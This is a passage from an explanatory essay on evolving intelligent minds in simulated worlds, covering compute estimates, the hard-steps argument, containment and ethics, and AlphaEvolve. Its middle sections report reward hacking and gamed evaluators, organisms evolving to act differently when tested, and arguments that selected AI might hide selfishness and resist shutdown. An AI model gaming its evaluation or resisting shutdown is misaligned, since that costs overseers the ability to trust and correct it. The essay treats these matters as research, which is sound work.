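2. **Step count:** it keeps track of how far it has gone in each direction and heads straight back to where it started.
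3. **Planning:** it remembers the layout of the land and chooses a route to the nearest water.

On the beach, all three creatures look much the same. Taking away the compass would not be enough to tell them apart, because a creature that counts steps or plans may need one too. An island would also be a poor test, since any straight line eventually leads to water. Bejjani and colleagues found that creatures without a compass struggled least on an island.

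A better test would use a new strip of land with sea to the west and east. The designer could let the creature explore it, then change the conditions and see what happens:

| Test | Compass rule | Step count | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creature sets out from the eastern shore and stays near it | Walks west across the whole strip | Returns to the eastern shore | Returns to the eastern shore |
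| A pond it has already visited is closer than the shore it left | Ignores the pond | Ignores the pond | Goes to the pond |
| A wall blocks the direct way back, but it knows of a gap | Walks into the wall | Walks into the wall | Heads for the gap from the start |
| The designer erases its memory while it is inland | Walks west as before | Gets lost | Gets lost unless it can see water |

A creature could still pass some of these tests with another simple rule. For example, one that turns right whenever it hits something might find the gap by following the wall. The designer should therefore record which way the creature sets off, and use several layouts with the wall and gap in different places.

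To find out whether a skill carries over, a designer would have to take creatures that evolved on the beach and test them in a lake. Bejjani and colleagues instead evolved a separate population in the lake.

Luck can look like ability if the designer tests many creatures and keeps the best. A creature that picks between two shores at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Among a thousand such creatures, there is a 62% chance that at least one will get a perfect score, so the winners need a second test on new maps.

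### When the simulator or the score is wrong

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories about evolution in computers and published 32 of them. They chose the stories for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often surprises happen, but they think the most common kind probably comes from a fitness function that rewards something other than what its designer intended.

These cases from their collection, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, each revealed a requirement that the designers had left out:

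| What the researchers wanted | What evolved | What they had left out |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that travel fast over land | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Speed must not come from the starting posture |
| Creatures that jump high | A heavy head on a long pole, which swung its foot into the air as it fell | The whole body must leave the ground |
| A program that sorts numbers correctly | A program that always returned an empty list | The output must contain all the numbers |
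| Creatures that swim fast | Creatures that gained free energy by twitching small body parts | The simulator must stay accurate during fast movements |
| Brakes that stop a landing aircraft gently | Forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero | The simulator must handle extreme forces |

The designer of the jumping experiment had already corrected its score once. The first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, so some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. The second was how far the originally lowest block rose, which led to the falling poles. The designer noticed the problem only by watching the creatures, because the scores alone looked like a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping.

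In another case, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

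Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the normal environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors. This behavior could evolve without the organisms understanding that someone was testing them, as long as the test differed from the rest of their lives.

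Similar problems still arise when language models rewrite programs and a computer selects the best versions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes the evolution of programs that choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in limited memory. The evaluator did not check whether each program kept to the permitted amount, so a program could break the limit and still score well. The researchers added the check and retested corrected programs. In a second case, they rejected the highest-scoring program and reported an earlier one.

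One defence is to stop programs from changing how they are scored. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model quickly. They can change almost any part of the code, but the evaluator supplies its own data and calculates the model's error itself.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheating program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs. Its system, Vesper, therefore has a second AI agent read the code of every program that passes, and excludes suspected cheats from reproduction. This check would be harder with evolved brains, because it is harder to work out the purpose of thousands of connection weights than the purpose of code.

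Creatures can still exploit faults in the simulator when they reproduce by surviving instead of by earning an explicit score. In the land and swimming experiments in the table, Karl Sims had to correct his simulator before more realistic movement evolved. Twitching had helped his swimmers win, and if it gives a creature free energy, it will also help that creature survive.

### What an evolved creature would want

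A creature can be intelligent and still pursue something its designer did not intend. If all the food in a world is red, creatures that seek food and creatures that seek red things leave equally many offspring, so selection favours neither goal. The difference appears only in a world with red poison or green food. Similarly, a population selected for solving its designer's problems may solve them only because doing so brings food or offspring.

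Chalmers finds evolution particularly worrying because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species, such as humans. He suggests that designers could gain some control by selecting for certain kinds of action. But Ofria's organisms show that behaviour under selection can differ between a test and normal life. Chalmers also points out that a very powerful system could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run.

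Greater intelligence might improve a creature's values. Immanuel Kant thought a fully rational being would also be moral, while David Hume thought a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. A designer who relied on Kant being right would be taking a large risk.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that companies may produce selfish AI even without running evolutionary simulations. AI systems vary, they pass features on to their successors, and the more successful ones spread. These are the minimal conditions for natural selection, which often produces selfish creatures. Hendrycks therefore expected competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

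Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the minimal conditions do not determine what selection favours. Dogs meet those conditions, but people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. What selection favours depends largely on who controls reproduction. Blind selection tends to favour creatures that look after themselves, whereas breeders can select for whatever they want. This does not make domestication safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and could breed AI systems for war.

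Boudry and Friederich find no compelling reason to expect natural selection to make commercial AI selfish, because people decide which systems to develop and release. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to resist being switched off if they competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations. A simulated world where reproduction depends on survival creates this competition by design. Their reassurance therefore applies better when the designer chooses which creatures reproduce than when survival determines it.

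One objection is that an intelligent AI could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, and that natural selection could have made it so only if selfishness had built up over generations without its designers successfully selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. Ofria's experiment gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, because a trait he was trying to remove built up unnoticed, without any intention to deceive, though he also found a way to stop it.

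Another objection is that breeding may change only part of a creature's nature. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that thousands of years of domestication have not removed the survival instinct from cattle or stopped all dogs from biting. A designer who first evolved intelligence through a struggle for survival and then bred the creatures for obedience might have the same difficulty. Some researchers also expect an AI to protect itself whatever its history, since it can achieve few goals once it is switched off. Boudry and Friederich leave this possibility aside in their published argument.

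In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed this distinction as similar to his own between domestication and blind evolution. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely people are to lose control. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN said in a release that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". It also warned that AI could pass on abilities acquired during its lifetime and improve itself by design, so it might evolve much faster than animals.

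### Whether a simulation could contain them

If evolved creatures might have dangerous goals, evolving them in a simulated world is safer than evolving them as robots, because they can act freely inside the simulation without acting directly on the outside world. Chalmers therefore recommends creating early AI in virtual worlds, where people can study its behaviour in many environments before deciding whether to give it more access.

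Chalmers does not think isolation could contain a superintelligence. A perfectly sealed world would be useless, because people could not observe it without letting information out, and what they observe can influence what they do. People would also be tempted to give a very capable system more access to benefit from it. He therefore treats complete isolation as an ideal that designers can only approximate, and expects isolation to work better for early systems than for later, more intelligent ones.

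His advice includes limiting what the creatures can learn about people. This would be easier at first with a population that evolved from nothing, because it would know only its own world. But the design of that world would still reveal something about its makers, and a designer who wanted the creatures to help with human problems would eventually have to tell them about humans.

Chalmers also suggests running the creatures' minds separately from the physics of their world. Polyworld, where brains are separate networks, is closer to this arrangement than Tierra, where the creatures are code in the world's own memory. Creatures that examined their own bodies would find no brains there. This would make it harder for them to study their own thinking, slow any self-improvement, and give people more time to decide what to do. But if the creatures built computers inside their world, they could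 try to create new minds on them.

### Whether their lives and deaths would matter

Switching off a dangerous world may be an ethical problem too. Chalmers writes that if its inhabitants were conscious, this would be "a form of genocide", and he suggests slowing the simulation down instead. There is no agreed way to tell whether a simulated creature is conscious. Some philosophers believe that only living tissue can produce consciousness, while others, including Chalmers, think the right organisation is enough, whatever the material.

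Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue that some artificial life could deserve as much moral consideration as animals or even humans. They do not think that being made by people would make a creature matter less. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, compare a creator's likely obligations to those of a parent to a child. On this view, a designer could not excuse a creature's suffering by pointing out that the creature would otherwise never have existed.

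A single run could involve a very large number of creatures that might suffer. If a world held 63,000 creatures at a time, as Bejjani and colleagues' largest worlds with vision did, and each lived for 1,000 steps, about 126 million would live and die in a run of two million steps. There is little reason to think that networks as simple as theirs can suffer. But the aim of the project is to produce much more capable minds, and the concern becomes more serious as it succeeds. Several conditions that seem to favour intelligence, such as predators and partners who cheat, might also make a conscious creature suffer.

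A designer could reduce the harm and still use selection, which requires only that some creatures have more offspring than others. The designer could let the creatures that fail live on in a separate world without reproducing, or could pause and store them. Keeping them alive would take more computation, and it is unclear whether an indefinite pause would be much better than death.

Making creatures content with their fate is more controversial. Boudry discusses a fictional cow bred to want to be eaten, and suggests that developers should perhaps aim for AI that similarly doesn't resist being switched off. He would prefer AI without life goals of its own. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially concerned about creating AI with human-level capacities that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. Breeding evolved minds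 for obedience might make them safer for people, but it could also wrong those minds if they deserved the same consideration as humans.

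## Estimating the computation and the number of attempts

The price of evolving a mind depends on how much computation a full run takes and on how many runs fail before one succeeds:

total cost = cost per attempt × expected number of attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the expected number of attempts needed is 1/p. With a chance of one in ten, a designer needs ten attempts on average, and 29 to be 95% sure of at least one success. Biologists can roughly count Earth's animals, which gives some idea of how much computation a planet-scale attempt would need. The number of attempts is much harder to estimate, because the only known success is the one that produced the people making the estimate.

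### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, line by line

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate every neuron in every animal for as long as neurons have existed. They began with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive today and gave each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This was deliberately high, since smaller insects have far fewer. They then multiplied the resulting 10²⁴ neurons by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

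They allowed a billion years of evolution and wanted the run to finish in one year, so the computer would have to work a billion times faster than life. It would need enough power to simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. Multiplying this by the FLOPS per neuron gives the speed of the computer, and multiplying again by the 32 million seconds in a year gives the total number of operations:

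| How the program simulates neurons | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons at once | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Extremely simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neurons divided into many compartments | 1.2–12 billion | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

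Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too small for the inputs they state. At 10³¹ FLOPS, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron for every 17 minutes of the animal's life. The apparent slip doesn't affect their conclusion. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, 10³¹ FLOPS was about a century away, 10³⁴ about 120 years and 10⁴⁴ almost 190.

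An attempt in this sense covers all the animals on a planet. Insects are not human ancestors, so someone who knew in advance which lineage would succeed could leave most of them out. A designer without that knowledge would also have to simulate the lineages that fail.

### The evolution anchor and the largest training runs

In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation for a report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. She treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit. If methods designed by people are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should not need more computation than natural selection used. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution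 Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm. A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴¹, the same as the lowest figure in the table. The match is partly a coincidence, because if a nematode has about 300 neurons, Cotra's inputs imply about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom's, but about thirty times as much computation per neuron as in their least demanding case.

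For comparison, training the language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The article also cites the research group Epoch's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in the computation available for training. Six years of growth at that rate would put the largest runs of 2026 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is about 500 trillion times larger, so an error of a factor of ten in this extrapolation would make little difference.

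If growth continued at the same rate, it would close this gap in about 26 years. But much of the growth came from companies spending more, and they cannot keep multiplying their budgets for that long. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast for AI was too late mainly because she expected the efficiency of training methods to grow by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled. That progress doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate 10²¹ worms, and shows only that an upper limit on the computation AI needs can be far above what engineers end up using.

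### What could make an attempt cheaper

A designer could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they knew of no good way to estimate the number.

Some of these values can be ruled out for some of the totals. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the lowest total in the table would leave 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the fastest computer of 2012 could have performed in three seconds. Researchers have used much more, for example in each POET run, without evolving anything like a human mind. Taking 25 orders off the highest total would leave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the extrapolated computation of today's largest training runs. But someone who thinks that evolving intelligence requires simulating neurons in such detail will probably also doubt that shortcuts could save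 so much.

The estimates already leave out the billions of years evolution spent on the chemistry of cells, which a designer can skip because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom counted only neurons and only the last billion years, so subtracting that chemistry again would count the saving twice.

Shorter tests would reduce the computation further. Suppose a creature normally lives for a month, but ten minutes are enough to see whether it can solve a problem. Simulating only those ten minutes reduces the computation by a factor of about 4,300. This works for abilities a creature is born with or acquires quickly, but selecting for learning that takes a month requires simulating the whole month.

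Selecting directly for intelligence could also reduce the computation. Much natural selection is driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. If only a thousandth of natural selection had favoured intelligence, a designer who selected for nothing else might need 1,000 times less computation. Together with the shorter tests, this would reduce 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 7 × 10³⁴, still more than 300 million times the extrapolated training run.

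Smaller populations might save more computation. If a particular useful mutation occurs once in a billion births, 10¹⁹ births produce it ten billion times, but a trillion births still produce it a thousand times, so the designer could use ten million times fewer creatures. But if progress depends on rare combinations of mutations, as it did in some of the Avida populations, many of the extra creatures would be useful.

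### What could make it dearer

Cotra's calculation, like Shulman and Bostrom's, leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals live. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that this could make the anchor too low by many orders of magnitude. Cotra assigns 10,000 FLOPS to each animal's brain, so simulating the world would take more computation than simulating the brains if it needed more than 10,000 FLOPS per animal.

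Ahuja and Schmidt compared this with the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. Running one copy of the game for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a negligible addition to the 10⁴¹ for the brains, but one copy could not hold 10²¹ animals. If each copy held a hundred, the designer would need 10¹⁹ copies, and the worlds would take 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, half a million times as much as the brains. Over 90% of the hardware's capacity is in its graphics card, which a world of worms might not need, but even without it the worlds would take far more computation than the brains.

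A simpler world could avoid most of this computation. A commenter on *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that evolving intelligence might be more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. In Bejjani and colleagues' grid world, for example, a brain with 22,000 weights needs about 44,000 operations per step, probably more than it takes to update the few cells the agent touches. But nobody knows whether a world that simple can produce general intelligence.

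At the other extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt give the calculation as 10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other organisms and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁶⁰ FLOP. This assumes only one operation per atom per second, which they consider much too low. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that intelligence requires nearly that much accuracy. They also considered letting evolved brains control robots, which would avoid the need to simulate an environment. But robots work in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

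Earth's energy supply gives another way to estimate a limit. Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt review, treated Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and Earth's yearly energy budget would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures at a temperature close to absolute zero. Erdil then reduced this figure because Earth is warmer than that, each FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real organisms are far less efficient than the minimum, and most of the energy does not contribute to evolution. He arrived at about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

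Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain or body and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, respectively. Their method and Cotra's both rely on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, so they are not fully independent. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Simulating Earth could therefore take more computation than a limit on the computation that happened on Earth would suggest.

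More computation would not help if the program could not represent a suitable brain. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and is also practical to search. Real brains have complicated wiring that changes during life, and a genome format might exclude an essential feature. The evolution anchor would then not be an upper limit, because a designer could use 10⁴¹ FLOP and have no chance of success.

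### Why one success says little about luck

Even a designer who knew exactly how much computation an attempt takes would have to guess how many attempts are needed. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that nearly every attempt would succeed, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is called an observation selection effect. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not so hard to evolve.

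Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main rules with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

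Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class, which here is everyone in the rooms. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely, since someone would be wondering about it either way. A low number was certain with heads but had only a 1% chance with tails. Seeing a low number therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

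Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours possibilities with more observers. Before you see your number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. The low number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect, so the probability of heads is 50%.

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves either on every planet with life or on one in a million, and that other evidence makes these equally likely. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption leaves the odds unchanged, because in both cases all such beings live on planets where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption makes the first case a million times as likely as the second, because the first has a million times as many planets with intelligent beings.

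Under SSA, the designer is equally likely to need one attempt or a million, so the expected number is about 500,000. Under SIA, the chance of needing a million is only one in a million, which adds about one attempt to the one needed otherwise, so the expected number is about two.

Another of Shulman's examples makes SIA seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. But the people in the directory exist whether or not they get a call, and it is debatable whether existing at all is like getting one.

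SIA also has consequences many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a slight probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that SIA can outweigh almost any biological evidence that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. But it doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if intelligence usually appeared early and filled the galaxy, few observers would find themselves, as we do, on an old planet with no sign of aliens.

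A designer who accepts SIA can therefore expect repeated attempts to account for a modest share of the total computation, but one who prefers SSA has to look at biology in more detail to estimate that share.

### What octopuses, crows and elephants add

Observers are certain to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not on other branches of the tree of life. Under SSA, clever animals on those branches are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The human line separated from the octopus line at least 560 million years ago, from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

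Memory, learning and tool use evolved from simple nervous systems like a worm's on several branches of the evolutionary tree, which would be strange if it took extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this part of evolution was probably not the difficult one. That is useful for a designer, who could start from something like a simple nervous system and would have to evolve the same abilities from there.

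Getting from the intelligence of crows and octopuses to human-level intelligence could still be the hard part. No other lineage has done it, although the first species to get there may prevent others from following. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat people at chess but does not become a general intelligence when it is made larger.

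Luck could also have been needed for something that all these animals share. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses may likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible and was very unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom find it somewhat plausible that early neurons had such a feature. Shulman thinks that early luck would matter less to engineers than recent luck, because they can study simple nervous systems and copy what works. They would still have to recognise which feature to copy.

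### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of humans' appearance suggests intelligence is very hard to evolve. Biology determines how long evolution typically needs, while the star determines how long a planet stays habitable, so we have no reason to expect the two periods to be similar. If evolution typically needed much less time than it had, most observers would appear early in their planet's habitable period. On current estimates, humans appeared about four fifths of the way through. If evolution typically needs much more time, intelligence evolves on very few planets, and on those it often appears only shortly before the habitable period ends. Carter therefore thought that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet stays habitable.

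He attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet's habitable life. If n such steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With three steps, for instance, doubling the time multiplies the chance by eight.

We can use the timing of our arrival to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Among planets that succeed before the deadline, a share of 0.8ⁿ do so in the first four fifths of the time. This share is 80% for one step and 21% for seven, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With fourteen steps it would be only 4%, so our arrival would be surprisingly early. On average, the time left after the last step equals the gap between steps, so if 4.4 billion years have passed and 1.1 billion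 remain, four hard steps fit best.

The estimated number of steps depends on how long Earth is expected to stay habitable. Carter first suggested one or two steps, because he expected Earth to remain habitable for as long as the Sun keeps burning steadily, about another five billion years. After scientists shortened that estimate, he revised the number upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Graham, Halevy and Abbot calculated in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) that land plants could survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if rock weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air more slowly than earlier models assumed. With that much time left, the best fit falls to between two and three steps.

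Fewer hard steps do not mean that intelligence is easier to evolve. In Hanson's example, a burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. When a burglar succeeds, the two easiest locks typically take very little time and the other three take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour each, so the 100-hour lock takes about as long as the one-hour lock. Timing can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not whether a step succeeds on one planet in three or one in a trillion.

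Hard steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, so it is very unlikely that two of them fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. There is probably at most one hard step between an ape's mind and a human's, though a single step could be enough to stop most attempts.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed evolution for billions of years, so he dismissed the possibility that it is fast. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can suggest several possible causes of such a delay. Their paper appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025, when Smithsonian Magazine covered it in *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*.

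The main delay Mills and colleagues discuss is the wait for enough oxygen. Early Earth had almost none in its air, and complex cells and animals need at least some. People need more than half of today's level to live long-term, and the air has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues suggest that each major stage evolved fairly soon, in geological terms, after the environment allowed it. The late arrival of suitable conditions, rather than a need for luck in evolution, would then explain why humans appeared so late.

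They also question the usual reason for calling a step hard, that it happened only once. Their five candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and humans. Some of these may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out. Plants, for example, owe their photosynthesis to a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebas are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know of this second origin.

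Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and some of the evidence fits his model well. Their five candidate hard steps are about 840 million years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest, which is roughly the even spacing that hard steps should produce. Their explanation is also weakest for the appearance of humans, the step that matters most here. The air contained enough oxygen for humans for about 400 million years before any appeared, so something else must explain that delay. And if the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, human evolution still depended on an unlikely event, but a geological one instead of a biological one.

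If evolution on Earth was delayed mostly by a lack of oxygen, a designer can provide suitable conditions from the start, making each attempt shorter and more likely to succeed. But if the delay came from waiting for rare accidents, the simulation also has to run until they happen. Telescopes may eventually provide evidence about which explanation is right, because hard early steps would make signs of life, or of oxygen, rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets.

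### If one planet in a million succeeds

Suppose that one planet in a million with simple life produces human-level intelligence. If the designer repeats the whole process for each attempt, the lowest total in the table rises from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Shorter tests and direct selection, which reduced the computation by about 6.6 orders of magnitude in the earlier example, would barely offset this increase.

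A designer may be able to skip some of the unlikely steps, however. If one in a thousand planets evolves nervous systems, and one in a thousand of those evolves human-level intelligence, a designer who starts with simple neural networks needs a thousand attempts on average, rather than a million.

The designer can also keep a run going, whereas a star eventually ends every attempt on a planet, including those that have completed all but one of the hard steps. In a comment that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, the AI researcher John Schulman says that many separate runs are much less useful than one run as long as all of them combined.

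The advantage depends on how many steps share the difficulty. Suppose again that an attempt of normal length succeeds one time in a million, that all the hard steps are equally hard, and that the population never loses a step it has completed. A single run would then need this much computation on average:

| Number of hard steps | Computation until success, in normal attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
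| 2 | about 1,400 |
| 3 | about 160 |
| 6 | about 19 |

If there are six hard steps, each takes on average about 3.2 times as long as a normal attempt, so all six together take about 19 times as long. The odds are a million to one only because all six have to happen within one planet's lifetime. If there is only one hard step, continuing a run is no better than starting again, although the designer can restart from a population saved just before that step.

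Erdil combined Schulman's point with a model by Hanson in which only about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that expands into space. He concluded that luck should add no more than about six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor, for a total of up to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. He argued that it might add nothing if all the abilities important for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because such a short period probably contains no hard step. But the evidence from crows and octopuses suggests that some of these abilities are much older.

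Running a simulation for longer does not help a population that has reached a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could happen with early nervous systems. Suppose many designs work, but only a few can evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever appears first takes over the world and prevents the others from evolving. A run that begins with the wrong design could then continue forever without success. The designer would need many separate starts, and might not be able to tell which were good until the creatures were already as intelligent as an octopus.

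All these budgets also depend on success being possible in the designer's world. A million planets differ in chemistry and climate, so some may have conditions that others lack, but a million runs of the same program differ only in their random numbers. If Lin is right that nobody knows which set of brain designs to search, all the runs could fail for the same reason, and the designer would have to vary the genome format and the world as well as the starting population.

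## Starting from trained models instead of from nothing

Estimates of the computation needed to evolve a mind assume that the designer starts with simple nervous systems. Some of the most successful recent uses of evolution in AI start with a trained language model instead. The model replaces random mutation by rewriting programs, as in the Core War experiments. The programs evolve, but most of the intelligence is in the language model from the start.

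### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that can score any later version automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
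3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. Correct programs with high scores join the database, and the process repeats from the second step.

AlphaEvolve can keep its programs varied by dividing them into separate populations or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A program that scores poorly now can then survive long enough to be developed into a better one.

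Matrix multiplication shows what this process can find. Multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains the advantage of evolving search programs instead of answers. Each call to a language model takes a lot of computation, but a good search program can then run many times with little.

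The company also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it sped up one step in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the system has slightly sped up the training of the kind of model it runs on.

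Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a second year of results. For example, a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids used to find workable plans in 14% of cases and now finds them in over 88%. The company reported these figures itself and chose which successes to publish.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

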